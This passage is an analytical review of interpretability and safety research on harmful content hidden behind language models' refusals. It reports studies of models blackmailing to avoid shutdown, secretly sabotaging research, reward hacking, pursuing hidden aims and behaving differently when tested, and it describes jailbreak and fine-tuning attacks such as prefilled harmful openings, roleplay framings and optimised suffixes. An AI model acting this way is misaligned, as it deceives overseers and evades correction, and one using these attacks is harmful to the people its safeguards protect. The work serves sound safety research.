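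In either case, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from its blackmail tests of Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the tests, according to a system card passage quoted by the software developer Willison. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did.

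However, recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory whose research they had reason to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said the scenario might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8. Similarly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model that mentions a test is behaving well because it suspects one.

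### Two models with known bad aims

Claude's lens readings would be easier to interpret if we knew what a misaligned model's readings looked like. Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its developers first trained it on invented documents that described ways to cheat, then rewarded it for success at coding, and then gave it safety training. By the end it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary programming requests. For one, which asked for a function to check credit-card numbers and had no test to cheat on, they forced the response to begin with "I" and read the activation at that word. In a normal version of the model, the activation read as "code", "request" and "prompt". In the versions trained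 to cheat, it read as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick".

The other model had a hidden aim. Its developers had taught it that the systems used to score answers in training had particular biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and that it should satisfy them without telling users. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" as the model began to respond, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

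These words are better evidence of a bad disposition than "leverage" was in the blackmail test, because nothing in the requests explains them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10 per cent of models are disposed to misbehave. If "leverage" appears in 95 per cent of those models and 90 per cent of the others when they read the affair emails, seeing it raises the probability that a model has this disposition only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. If "fraud" appears during a routine coding task in 90 per cent of those models and 1 per cent of the others, seeing it raises the probability to about 91 per cent.

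Even unexplained words can come from something other than a harmful aim. In the cheating model, "fake" and "fraud" were already common after the training on documents, before anyone had rewarded it for cheating. Training a model on a narrow subject can leave traces of that subject in its activations on unrelated text, so the words may partly reflect what the model had read about. However, rewarded practice at coding strengthened the signal, and safety training weakened it without removing it, so the readings also partly followed changes in the model's behaviour.

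The outside reviewer was not very impressed by the result for the cheating model, since its misalignment was probably easy to detect. The reviewer was much more impressed by the discovery of "reward" and "bias" in the other model, because many researchers had needed some time to find that model's aim, but doubted how far the result would generalise to models that nobody had trained to have a narrow aim. In both cases the researchers also knew what they were looking for, whereas an auditor of a commercial model would not know what secret aims it might have.

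### Features that hold misalignment back

OpenAI research bears more directly on the third premise because it found internal features that counteract misbehaviour. A model trained on bad advice about one subject can become malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o models before and after such training. Earlier work had looked at the features that became more active, while this study examined the thousand that weakened the most and strengthened each one to see whether the model recovered.

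Several features had this effect, many of them related to answering questions or giving advice. The most effective, which the researchers called the "assistant persona" feature, was also the one that training on bad advice had weakened most. It normally activates most strongly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When the researchers strengthened it, the misalignment score fell below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1 per cent of answers were incoherent.

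Bad training may both create an active tendency to misbehave and weaken the protective features that would oppose it. This explanation fits the results better than another possible reading, that a helpful assistant conceals a malicious model and bad training exposes it. If the model were malicious underneath, weakening the protective features in the original model should reveal this. In many cases it had only a limited effect, perhaps because there was little for those features to suppress. By contrast, features related to misaligned personas could push a model towards misbehaviour or away from it.

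Ordinary models contain features that can produce bad behaviour when strengthened enough. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, found one that responds to heated political argument. Strengthening it in well-behaved models made them more malicious and more likely to endorse users' mistaken beliefs. The researchers compared such effects with those of random features, the kind of control the blackmail experiment lacked. But a model can represent outrage without being disposed to cause it, so a feature that leads to misconduct only when researchers force it far above its normal level provides little support for the second premise.

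The assistant persona also makes the third premise harder to apply. If the persona keeps a model from giving malicious answers, it could be an external restraint on the model or part of the model's own character. People's characters also come partly from training, and we don't usually say that someone raised to be honest is only suppressing lies. A better question is whether the persona guides behaviour across many situations, including ones where nobody seems to be watching.

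### Aristotle's continent person

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it matters that someone has to resist a bad desire. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (in the chapter *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*), Aristotle says that neither the continent person nor the temperate person gives in to bodily pleasures against reason. But the continent person has bad desires and resists them, while the temperate person has none and takes no pleasure in what reason forbids.

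Suppose Claude wants to blackmail the executive but decides not to because it would be wrong. The first two premises are true of it, but the third isn't. Claude would be continent, unlike the shopper who feared the cameras, because its values would stop it. It would still be misaligned if alignment requires having no harmful inclinations, but it could be aligned if alignment requires only good values that reliably prevail.

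John McDowell, a contemporary philosopher influenced by Aristotle, argues that a virtuous person doesn't weigh the attractions of a wrong action against the reasons not to do it. Virtue silences those attractions, so they no longer count as reasons at all. On this view, an assistant that seriously weighed the benefits of blackmail would be flawed even if it always decided against blackmail.

Researchers could test whether a model outweighs or silences a reason for blackmail by varying what the assistant would lose in the shutdown and seeing whether the rate of blackmail changes. Suppose a model chooses between refusing, which has a score of 5, and blackmail, whose score equals what the model stands to gain. Softmax gives blackmail a probability of 1.8 per cent when the gain is 1 and 27 per cent when it is 4. If the model has silenced the gain as a reason, the score for blackmail stays at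 0, and its probability is 0.7 per cent in both cases. Researchers therefore couldn't require the rate to be exactly zero, even for a model that silences the reason.

*The continence of virtue* disputes McDowell's standard, arguing that virtue and continence differ only in degree and that virtue is continence that has become more stable and effective with practice. Doing the right thing can mean losing something valuable, and a good person may be sorry about the loss. Someone who risks their life for others should still value it, and we would admire their courage less if they didn't care whether they lived. Similarly, an assistant could represent its shutdown as a loss and still be entirely unwilling to blackmail anyone to prevent it.

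If the difference is one of degree, a suppressed inclination isn't enough to show that a model is misaligned. We would also need to know how strong the inclination is and how reliably the model resists it. But the same essay accepts that we would expect a virtuous person never to be tempted by some acts, such as gross cruelty to children. An assistant that has to resist a slight tendency to flatter users might be good enough, but one that has to resist an inclination to murder is harder to call aligned, even if it succeeds every time.

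### Whether the words are desires or thoughts

This argument assumes that the model has something like a desire. A person can think of an action without wanting to do it, and can even think of it because they don't want to do it. Psychologists call some of these thoughts intrusive. A new parent may suddenly picture dropping the baby and feel horrified. The image is vivid partly because the parent cares so much about the child's safety, and treating it as a plan would be a mistake.

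A language model may also need to represent something in order to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model sentences that implied a concept, such as a description of a holiday with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. When they removed "France" in the earlier part of the layers the lens can read, the model could still name the country, but it failed about five times as often when asked to name a different one. Removing a similar concept by the same amount had much less effect.

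So "blackmail" in Claude's activations might be part of what prevents blackmail. If it works like "France" did, removing it would make blackmail more common. The missing p₂ measurement would help distinguish a thought that helps Claude avoid blackmail from an inclination to commit it.

Gurnee and colleagues also found what resembles a reaction to an intrusive thought. When they told a model not to think about a subject, the subject usually still appeared in the lens readings. In a post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of these trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the model before post-training. Neither appeared when the researchers told the models to think about the subject. The researchers take this only as a tentative sign that the model monitors its own thinking, because the words could be a response to the instruction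 rather than to the failure to follow it.

A desire should show up in what a model favours as well as in what it represents. One experiment suggests how to look for this. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin an answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens readings, and much less when the answer began with the option Claude preferred. Claude still went on to argue for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases.

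Researchers could do the same in the blackmail test by making Claude start by declining in some runs and by threatening the executive in others. If "BUT" appears only after the threat, blackmail goes against Claude's preferences. If it appears after Claude declines, the second premise becomes more plausible, because "BUT" would then be an objection to doing the right thing. This test would still need controls, since "BUT" might just mark an unlikely turn in the story.

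The evidence suggests that most of the words in the unaltered blackmail runs are closer to thoughts than to desires. They fit what Claude was reading, and Claude did not act on them. In the 13 runs where Claude attempted blackmail, it treated the shutdown as a threat and chose blackmail to prevent it, which is much closer to acting on a desire. The hidden-aim model is closer still, because it represented its aim while answering unrelated questions and pursued it when it had the chance.

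### Why the reason for suppression matters

The same harmful words can appear in lens readings before a safe answer for different reasons. The model may have judged the action wrong, expected to get caught, doubted that the situation was real, lacked the means to act, or never had the goal of acting. Only some of these reasons support the misalignment argument, and a researcher who has only the readings and the answer can't tell which applies.

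Researchers can separate a model's reasons for restraint by changing one condition at a time. If the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching, its restraint depended on oversight. If it behaves worse only when the scenario becomes more convincing, it had held back because it doubted the scenario was real. If it refuses in both conditions but gives in when researchers weaken its representations of ethical concepts, something that deserves to be called its values was holding it back. The third premise would be false of that model, even if its activations contained alarming words.

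The right safeguard also depends on why a model holds back. Lynch and colleagues make this point about the reasons models misbehave, but it also applies to models that behave well. If a model declines blackmail because it suspects a test, its developer should not make the test more obvious. For Sonnet 4.5, the ablation suggests that most of the restraint comes from ethical objections and a small part from suspicion of a test. The misalignment argument applies to that small part, and the 13 blackmail attempts are a reason to take it seriously.

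## The argument that suppressed harm makes a model easier to break

A model with good values can still be dangerous if an attacker or a careless customer can switch off whatever makes it refuse. The argument from robustness therefore doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do:

1. A model can still produce harmful answers after safety training.
2. What suppresses those answers is thin, or separate enough from the rest of the model to fail on its own.
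3. Ordinary pressures, such as reworded requests and further training, weaken it.
4. The harmful computation behind a refusal is therefore a risk, even in a well-meaning model.

A hospital that keeps morphine in a cabinet with a flimsy lock has a security problem even if nobody on the staff wants to steal it, and the problem grows with the amount of morphine in the cabinet.

The first premise has good support. Arditi and colleagues got harmful answers from thirteen models by removing one direction from their activations. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), the knowledge behind such answers survives even when researchers prune the weights a model uses to generate them.

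But a model can have that knowledge without computing anything harmful while it refuses. The argument therefore also needs evidence that harmful content in a model's activations affects how easy it is to break.

### Safety in the first few words

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken model. They then compared a safety-trained model with the base model it came from, one token at a time, as both read through the answers. At each position, the KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities for the next token differ:

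KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the safety-trained model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. Suppose there are only two possible opening words, "Sorry" and "Sure". If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.54. If, at a later position, the safety-trained model gives two possible words 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is only about 0.02.

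For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the safety-trained model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues called this shallow alignment.

They also showed that the opening words alone can greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. The safety-trained version normally almost never answered these requests, but it gave harmful answers to 42.1 per cent of them when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57 per cent when they supplied forty.

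Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to how developers train models. The example responses people write don't start a harmful answer and then refuse, so the model isn't trained to stop partway. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, but a model that already opens with a refusal rarely writes harmful openings, so training rarely penalizes them.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem to similar effect, in which the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens and leaves later predictions close to the base model's. The training penalty for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 but, once the refusal has begun, gives each later word 0.9. The penalty is 4.6 for the first word and 0.1 for each later one, so training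 has little left to correct after the opening.

Shallow alignment also makes refusals easy to remove by further training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

The third premise is about ordinary pressures, and for most models a deliberate attack on the weights isn't an ordinary pressure. Training on a harmless task is a better test. After the researchers trained Llama to summarise conversations, it gave harmful answers to 23.4 per cent of requests. But the same training raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent, and training on mathematics problems raised Llama's only to 3.3 per cent. So ordinary training can weaken refusals a great deal, but how much depends on the model and the task.

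### Deepening the suppressor, or using its shallowness

One of two remedies Qi and colleagues proposed was to train the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. After this training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. It fell only by about half, from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent, against an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The model was still vulnerable to retraining on harmful data.

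The other remedy limits how far later training can change the first five tokens of a response. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the rate was 4.6 per cent with this limit and 88.9 per cent without it. Llama still learned two of three harmless tasks about as well with the limit as without it, but its accuracy on the third, mathematics problems, was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7.

More recent training methods change the model's behavior further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured suppression as the logarithm of an unsafe token's probability in the unaligned model minus its logarithm in the aligned one. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with staged training. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and staged training makes it about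 8,000 times less likely. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found that divergence from the base model was high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. Divergence shows only that a model has changed, but staged training also made models more resistant to forced openings.

Other researchers treat shallowness as something a developer can use. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies the words on which a safety-trained model and its base model differ most in confidence, and protects a small set of them during later training. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHALLOWDEFEND* that if a few early words determine the rest of a response, the developer should choose those words. Their model begins each turn by assessing what the user wants, then writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. In one version, the training reward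 checks only whether the decision was right for that conversation and whether a reply followed.

They tested this on attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Llama 3.1 8B responded safely in 59.9 per cent of conversations before the change and 90.4 per cent after it, and Qwen3 8B improved from 46.1 to 93.4 per cent. The models also refused harmless requests more often. On one test of mistaken refusals, Llama's rate rose from 10 to 20.4 per cent and Qwen's from 7.2 to 26.4 per cent.

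Ma and colleagues tested whether the written decision mattered by replacing it. When they inserted a decision to refuse, even models without the new training gave only safe replies. When they inserted a decision to comply, the safety of those models collapsed, while models with the training stayed far safer. The training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision.

The protection was still limited. When the researchers inserted the opening of a harmful answer after a decision to refuse, all the models became less safe as the inserted text grew longer. The trained Llama resisted short insertions well, but the trained Qwen was soon little better than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues designed their defence for attackers who control only the user's messages and so can't insert text into the response.

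The second premise is therefore true of many models but not of language models in general. A developer can make the suppressor deeper or make its early decision harder to override. Both changes leave the model's harmful knowledge in place, so we can't learn from them whether a model with more harmful content behind its refusals is easier to break.

### Two models with the same refusals

Yang and colleagues, who found "phishing" behind a refusal, designed their study to find out whether two models that refuse equally well can differ in what their activations contain, and whether the difference matters later.

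Yang and colleagues started from base Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and trained two versions of each. The direct version was trained on 1,000 safe responses. The exposed version was trained first on 1,000 harmful responses to the same requests, then on the same safe ones. They repeated the procedure three times at each size. On a standard set of 320 harmful requests, both versions at every size gave harmful answers less than half a per cent of the time on average, so they would have scored as about equally safe on a test of their outputs.

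The researchers then used the Jacobian lens to read the models' activations during responses to 800 other harmful requests, 100 for each of eight kinds of hazard. They took readings at the first token of each response and a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through it. Each reading gives the twenty highest-ranked words. The main score covers the layers between 45 and 90 per cent of the way through the model.

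A language model scored every word from 1 to 3 for how concretely it related to the request's hazard. The scoring was blind to which version of the tested model each word came from. In a second pass, the scoring model assigned each relevant word one of six roles. A word counted only if it scored 3 and named a harmful goal or a means of achieving one. Words for recognising or preventing the danger did not count. The final score is the average number of qualifying words per list of twenty.

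People checked 110 words that the language model had scored as explicit hazards and confirmed 107 of them. They judged whether each word was harmful but not whether the language model had given it the right role, and the result depends on both.

The exposed models averaged more harmful words per list than the direct models at all three sizes. The gap was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 words per list, and was about 0.07 in the other two. It was near zero in the first layer and grew in deeper layers, reaching 0.255 in one layer near the middle of the 4-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, however, the exposed version had fewer harmful words than the direct one for two hazards: cyber abuse, and hate and harassment.

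### What a tenth of a word can carry

A gap of 0.106 amounts to one extra harmful word in every nine or ten lists of twenty words. The 4-billion-parameter model produces 72 lists for each request, so the exposed version has about eight more harmful words among its 1,440 than the direct version. Those eight may include repeats, since the same word can appear in several layers, as "phishing" did.

The size of the gap also depends on the lens. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement on one training run at each model size. With the Jacobian lens, the gaps ranged from 0.100 to 0.121. With the simpler logit lens, they were 0.052 and 0.035 for the two larger models, and the smallest model had no clear gap. When the researchers read both versions through a single Jacobian lens fitted to the raw model, the gaps rose to between 0.136 and 0.302. The gap has the same direction in most of these results,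 so it is probably real.

Even a real difference between the models could come from familiarity with the subjects. The exposed model trained on the same 1,000 requests twice, once with harmful answers and once with safe ones, while the direct model saw them only once. A better comparison would give the direct model 1,000 extra training examples about the same dangers, written for people who want to prevent them. If the gap disappeared, familiarity would explain it, rather than anything left over from the harmful training.

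The text of the refusals might also contribute. Three of the four readings come from partway through a response, when each version was already processing its own words. If the exposed model mentioned the hazard more often while refusing, its activations would probably contain more words for the hazard.

Yang and colleagues trained both versions on up to 1,000 harmful examples and tested them along the way to see whether one would break faster than the other. The table gives the percentage of the 320 requests that each version answered harmfully, averaged over three runs.

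| Parameters | Gap in harmful words per list | Direct version, after 200 examples | Exposed version, after 200 examples | Direct version, after 1,000 examples | Exposed version, after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion | 0.11 | 32.9% | 44.8% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.07 | 43.3% | 47.3% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

The exposed versions broke faster at first. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference after 200 examples was about 12 percentage points, much larger than the variation between runs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was 4 points, smaller than the 7 or 8 points by which each version's results varied between runs.

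These results support the claim that training history can make a model easier to break without changing its refusals. But the direct versions broke too. The 4-billion-parameter one, which had never trained on harmful answers, went from 0.2 to 32.9 per cent after 200 examples. Earlier exposure to such answers made the rise about 12 points larger, so most of the weakness was common to both versions.

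The results are weaker evidence that the harmful words caused the difference. The model with the largest gap in words had the largest difference in behaviour after 200 examples but the smallest after 1,000. The later training also used harmful answers that the exposed model had already seen, and that model may have relearned them quickly for reasons that have little to do with the words a lens shows during a refusal.

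Yang and colleagues describe a more direct test, checking whether the hazards with the largest gap in words are also those where the exposed model later behaves worst, but they don't report the result. They also didn't remove the harmful representations to see whether the exposed model became harder to break, as the counterfactual test for suppression would require. Without that experiment, the gap in words could be part of the weakness or only a trace of the training that caused it.

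### When refusal collapses and recognition remains

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found little sign that retraining makes a model answer harmful requests by destroying its ability to recognise them. They trained three coding models on 300 harmful examples each, and the models then complied with 97 to 98.5 per cent of harmful cybersecurity requests. A probe could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the late layers, with a score above 0.97 for every model, where 0.5 is chance.

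The researchers trained separate probes for each model before and after the harmful training. A high score afterward therefore shows that the information was still there, but not that it was in the same form or that the part of the model responsible for refusing could still use it. The probes might also have relied partly on vocabulary differences between the harmful and harmless requests.

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues similarly found that training models to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on their internal judgement of whether a request was harmful. The two studies are good evidence that refusal can fail while harm recognition still works, as the second premise allows. They also suggest that a detector that reads a model's harm recognition might keep working as a safeguard after retraining has removed the refusal.

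Tian and colleagues also found that a model can start to refuse and then fail to follow through. They retrained one of the models on harmful programming examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. This happened even in 22 of the 32 cases where the model initially gave refusal a probability above 0.9.

This complicates the theory of shallow alignment. Qi and colleagues made a model without safety training mostly safe by forcing it to open with a refusal, but a model that has learned from harmful answers may still give one after the same opening, so protecting the first words may not be enough. Tian and colleagues' defence preserves the model's original probabilities for the first token and trains it on complete refusals. Compared with undefended retraining, it reduced harmful compliance by 72 percentage points on average. The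 two parts together worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test.

### Whether jailbreaks hide the harm or block the refusal

Retraining changes the weights, but most attackers can change only what they type. Researchers disagree about what a successful jailbreak does inside the model. It might keep the model from detecting that the request is harmful, or it might leave that detection intact but keep it from triggering a refusal.

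He, Wang and colleagues found evidence in *JailbreakScope* that jailbreaks disguise the harm in a request. They trained probes to separate ordinary safe requests from ordinary harmful ones, then applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak in five models. In the early layers, the probes classed most of the jailbreaks as safe. In the last layer of Llama 2 7B, they classed some jailbreaks as harmful but still classed others as safe, including one that puts the request inside nested fictional stories.

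A probe trained on ordinary requests may be unreliable on jailbreaks, which are often long and strange. The probe might classify a jailbreak as safe because its form is unfamiliar, even if the model has detected the harm in some other way.

He and colleagues also found a case that fits neither side of the disagreement. In Llama 2 7B, one attention head contributes strongly to refusals and another to agreement. A jailbreak that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request left the refusal head at almost exactly its normal strength for such requests, but raised the agreement head from about zero to 98 per cent of its usual level for safe requests. This attack may have succeeded by outweighing the refusal rather than blocking it.

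Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared many jailbreaks using 352 harmful requests. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks weakened a harmfulness direction at the end of the request. But the jailbreaks that weakened it most were not the most successful, and some very successful ones weakened it much less.

They then tested how much this reduction mattered. For each kind of jailbreak, they computed the average change it made to the activations, and subtracted that change while the model responded to other jailbreaks that had succeeded. In Vicuna 13B, this cut the success rate from 100 to about 2 per cent. When they first removed the harmfulness direction from the change, the success rate fell only to 48 per cent, so much of the effect depended on that direction. In MPT 7B, removing it hardly mattered, since the success rate after the subtraction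 was 6.6 per cent instead of 4.5.

Ball and colleagues conclude that reducing perceived harm is a central mechanism of jailbreaks in almost all the models they studied, but not the only one. However, their harmfulness direction may partly represent refusal. They validated it by showing that it made models refuse harmless questions, but Zhao and colleagues found that a refusal direction can do that too. Zhao and colleagues also found that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

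*HARC* largely reconciles these findings by measuring harm and refusal separately for three jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B. Telling the model to play a character without restrictions left the harm signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal. Rewriting the request to sound acceptable did the reverse, and disguising it as a programming task suppressed both. Studies that use different jailbreaks should therefore be expected to disagree.

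A further problem is that the rewritten request succeeded even though the refusal signal was active. The signal may have been too weak to stop the answer, or the direction may measure something other than the model's readiness to refuse.

The harm signal returned once the model began to answer. As the model responded to the first two jailbreaks, its activations resembled those for openly harmful answers, and with the third they moved partway towards that pattern. This is less surprising than recognising the harm in a disguised request, because the model could now read its own harmful text. The signal usually returned too late to change the answer. When the researchers trained the harm and refusal signals to activate together in both the request and the response, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell by a factor of about 4.7 in each of two models.

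When a jailbreak blocks or outweighs the refusal, the suppressor has failed while the model still represents the request as harmful, which is close to what the robustness argument describes. If the jailbreak instead hides the harm, the model may process the request like any other, with nothing to suppress. This second kind of attack could still break a model that never computed anything harmful behind its refusals.

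### Why rare escapes matter

Even a very reliable suppressor can let through many harmful answers if enough people use the model. Suppose it fails once in every million requests. Over a billion requests, the expected number of failures is

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

The expected number of failures depends on which requests the failure rate covers. If it covers only harmful requests, and one request in a thousand is harmful, then a billion requests include a million harmful ones and the expected number of failures is one. The calculation also assumes that requests come at random, but an attacker can try again after a refusal and tell other people what worked. A wording that defeats the suppressor may be extremely rare among ordinary requests, but thousands of people can use it once someone has found it.

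Testing can't easily rule out failures this rare. If a model refuses all of 320 harmful requests chosen at random, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate on such requests is below about 0.9 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require about three million requests without a failure. Yang and colleagues compared the two versions of each model on 320 requests, so the matching refusals they found don't rule out a difference in rarer failures.

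This is a good reason to want evidence beyond a model's outputs. If a developer could tell from the activations which of two apparently safe models was closer to failing, they could learn this without running millions of tests. So far, no study has shown that such readings predict rare harmful outputs. Two models that each fail once in a million requests will also both produce about a thousand failures in a billion requests, even if only one of them drafts harmful answers before refusing.

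### Whether the gate is the faulty part

The main objection to the robustness argument is that the knowledge that makes a model useful can also make it dangerous. A pharmacist has to know which doses kill, and a hospital has to stock morphine even though it can be misused. On this view, if a model gives dangerous information to the wrong person, the defect is in the safeguard that should have stopped it, and the developer should fix that safeguard.

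Several of the remedies support this objection. Qi and colleagues kept Llama's rate of harmful answers below 5 per cent by limiting changes to its first few tokens, and their method did not remove harmful knowledge. Ma and colleagues made their models much safer by training them to write down a decision. If suppressed harmful content were the main source of the weakness, repairs to the suppression mechanism should not have worked so well.

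Yang and colleagues accept part of the objection. They compare a model to a human expert, who can understand a dangerous procedure and still act safely, and they don't treat knowledge of hazards as a fault. But they reply that models that refuse equally well can differ in how accessible harmful goals and means are, and can then respond differently to the same harmful training. A developer who tests only refusals would miss both differences. Inspecting the activations could reveal the difference in accessibility before anyone retrained the model, which would help a company that had bought a model without knowing its history.

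This is a good argument for inspecting suppressed content, but it doesn't show that the content made the model easier to break. The exposed model might have broken faster because its earlier training left it with a weaker refusal mechanism, which worked just as often but was easier to undo. Researchers could test this by swapping or removing the representations behind the harmful words while leaving the refusal mechanism alone, then repeating the harmful training. If the exposed model still broke faster, the weaker refusal mechanism would be the better explanation.

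How much the contents matter also depends on whether the company releases the weights. If it keeps them private, it can protect the gate when customers train the model, watch for signs that the model has detected harm, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once it releases them, anyone can remove the gate, and what they can then get from the model depends on the knowledge it contains, whether or not it was computing anything harmful when it refused.

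## The argument that suppression is healthy self-correction

Harmful content behind a refusal may also be a good sign. An editor who cuts a libellous sentence has to read it first, and a model may similarly need to represent harm in order to avoid it. This argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To decline a request for the right reason, a model has to represent the harm in it.
2. A safeguard exists to detect harmful continuations and override them.
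3. A suppressed harmful computation is therefore a sign that the safeguard is working.

The argument is stronger for recognizing harm than for drafting harmful content. A model needs some representation of harm to see what is wrong with a request for a phishing email, but it doesn't need to start composing the email. If it does start, a safeguard that stops it has worked, but that doesn't make the draft healthy, and developers should still find out why the model started. To show that such drafts are healthy, the argument needs evidence that drafting something harmful helps a model refuse well.

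### Refusing for the right reason

A model can refuse without understanding what is wrong with a request. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, uses a judge to decide whether each response is a refusal and whether it shows awareness of the specific hazard. Refusals that show awareness count as genuine, and the rest as blind. Counting only refusals could make a damaged model that declines without understanding look safe. But the judge is given only the image, the request and the response, so a curt refusal from a model that recognised the hazard would also count as blind.

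Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia was genuine in this sense, because it depended on information about the danger. Its refusal to explain how to detect a bomb was closer to blind. Between these extremes, a model can respond to harm crudely. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that OLMo-3-7B's refusals seemed to draw on a single dimension for harm and had little to do with the severity of the user's intent.

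So good refusals do depend on representing harm, as the argument requires. None of this evidence shows that they depend on a draft.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped itself

Lindsey and colleagues provide the most detailed account of a model correcting itself. They gave Haiku a jailbreak that hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote a sentence that began to answer the request, then broke off with "However" and declined to give details.

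The researchers' graph of the computation suggested that Haiku wrote the weapon's name without first identifying the request as being about a weapon. Separate operations computed different letters, and each independently raised the probability of the right output, but nothing inside the model combined the letters into the concept. Haiku even had about a 10 per cent chance of getting the end of the word wrong. It could not detect the danger before writing the word, because it did not yet represent what it was about to write.

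After writing the name, Haiku could read it but still didn't refuse. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active, but at only about 30 and 10 per cent of the levels they reached when a user asked the same thing directly. The researchers suspected that Haiku had represented a weapon and a request for instructions without connecting them. To test this, they took a feature for making the weapon and activated it at the name, at ten times its strength later in the response. The harmful-request features became active, and Haiku could refuse immediately. Features for the weapon in general had a much weaker effect. They raised the probability of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to 6 per cent, and didn't make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength.

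Haiku made the connection when it began its answer by restating the request. Features for making the weapon then became about 80 per cent as active as they were for the direct question, but Haiku had only about a 5 per cent chance of refusing at that point. Slightly later, about 30 per cent of possible continuations still avoided the specifics. After giving the first specific detail, Haiku almost always finished the clause or sentence.

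The graph suggested that the refusal was delayed because features for harmful requests had to combine with features for the start of a new sentence to produce "However". The researchers tested this by switching off the new-sentence features. When they also held attention fixed, so that the model drew on the same earlier tokens as before, Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and went straight to a refusal. When they let attention change, Haiku continued with the harmful answer. The start of a sentence therefore seems to enable the refusal, but mainly through attention, which the graph doesn't explain. The jailbreak also became somewhat more effective when the response had no breaks between sentences, which suggests that the model's tendency to finish a grammatical sentence was delaying the refusal.

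### Whether a late correction is a success

In the engineering sense, Haiku's response was a failure because some harmful text reached the user, though the correction limited the damage. How much a late correction helps depends on where the harm lies in the answer. An assistant that stops after the first step of a long procedure still withholds most of what the user wanted, but it can't withhold a password it has already revealed.

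The case also fits the self-correction argument less well than it first appears to. Haiku wrote part of the harmful answer and detected the harm from those words, rather than drafting the answer internally, inspecting it and rejecting it. It then kept answering until the end of the sentence, even though it had already detected the harm. A safeguard has to stop harmful output as well as detect it, so a developer who found only that the model had detected the harm would overestimate its safety.

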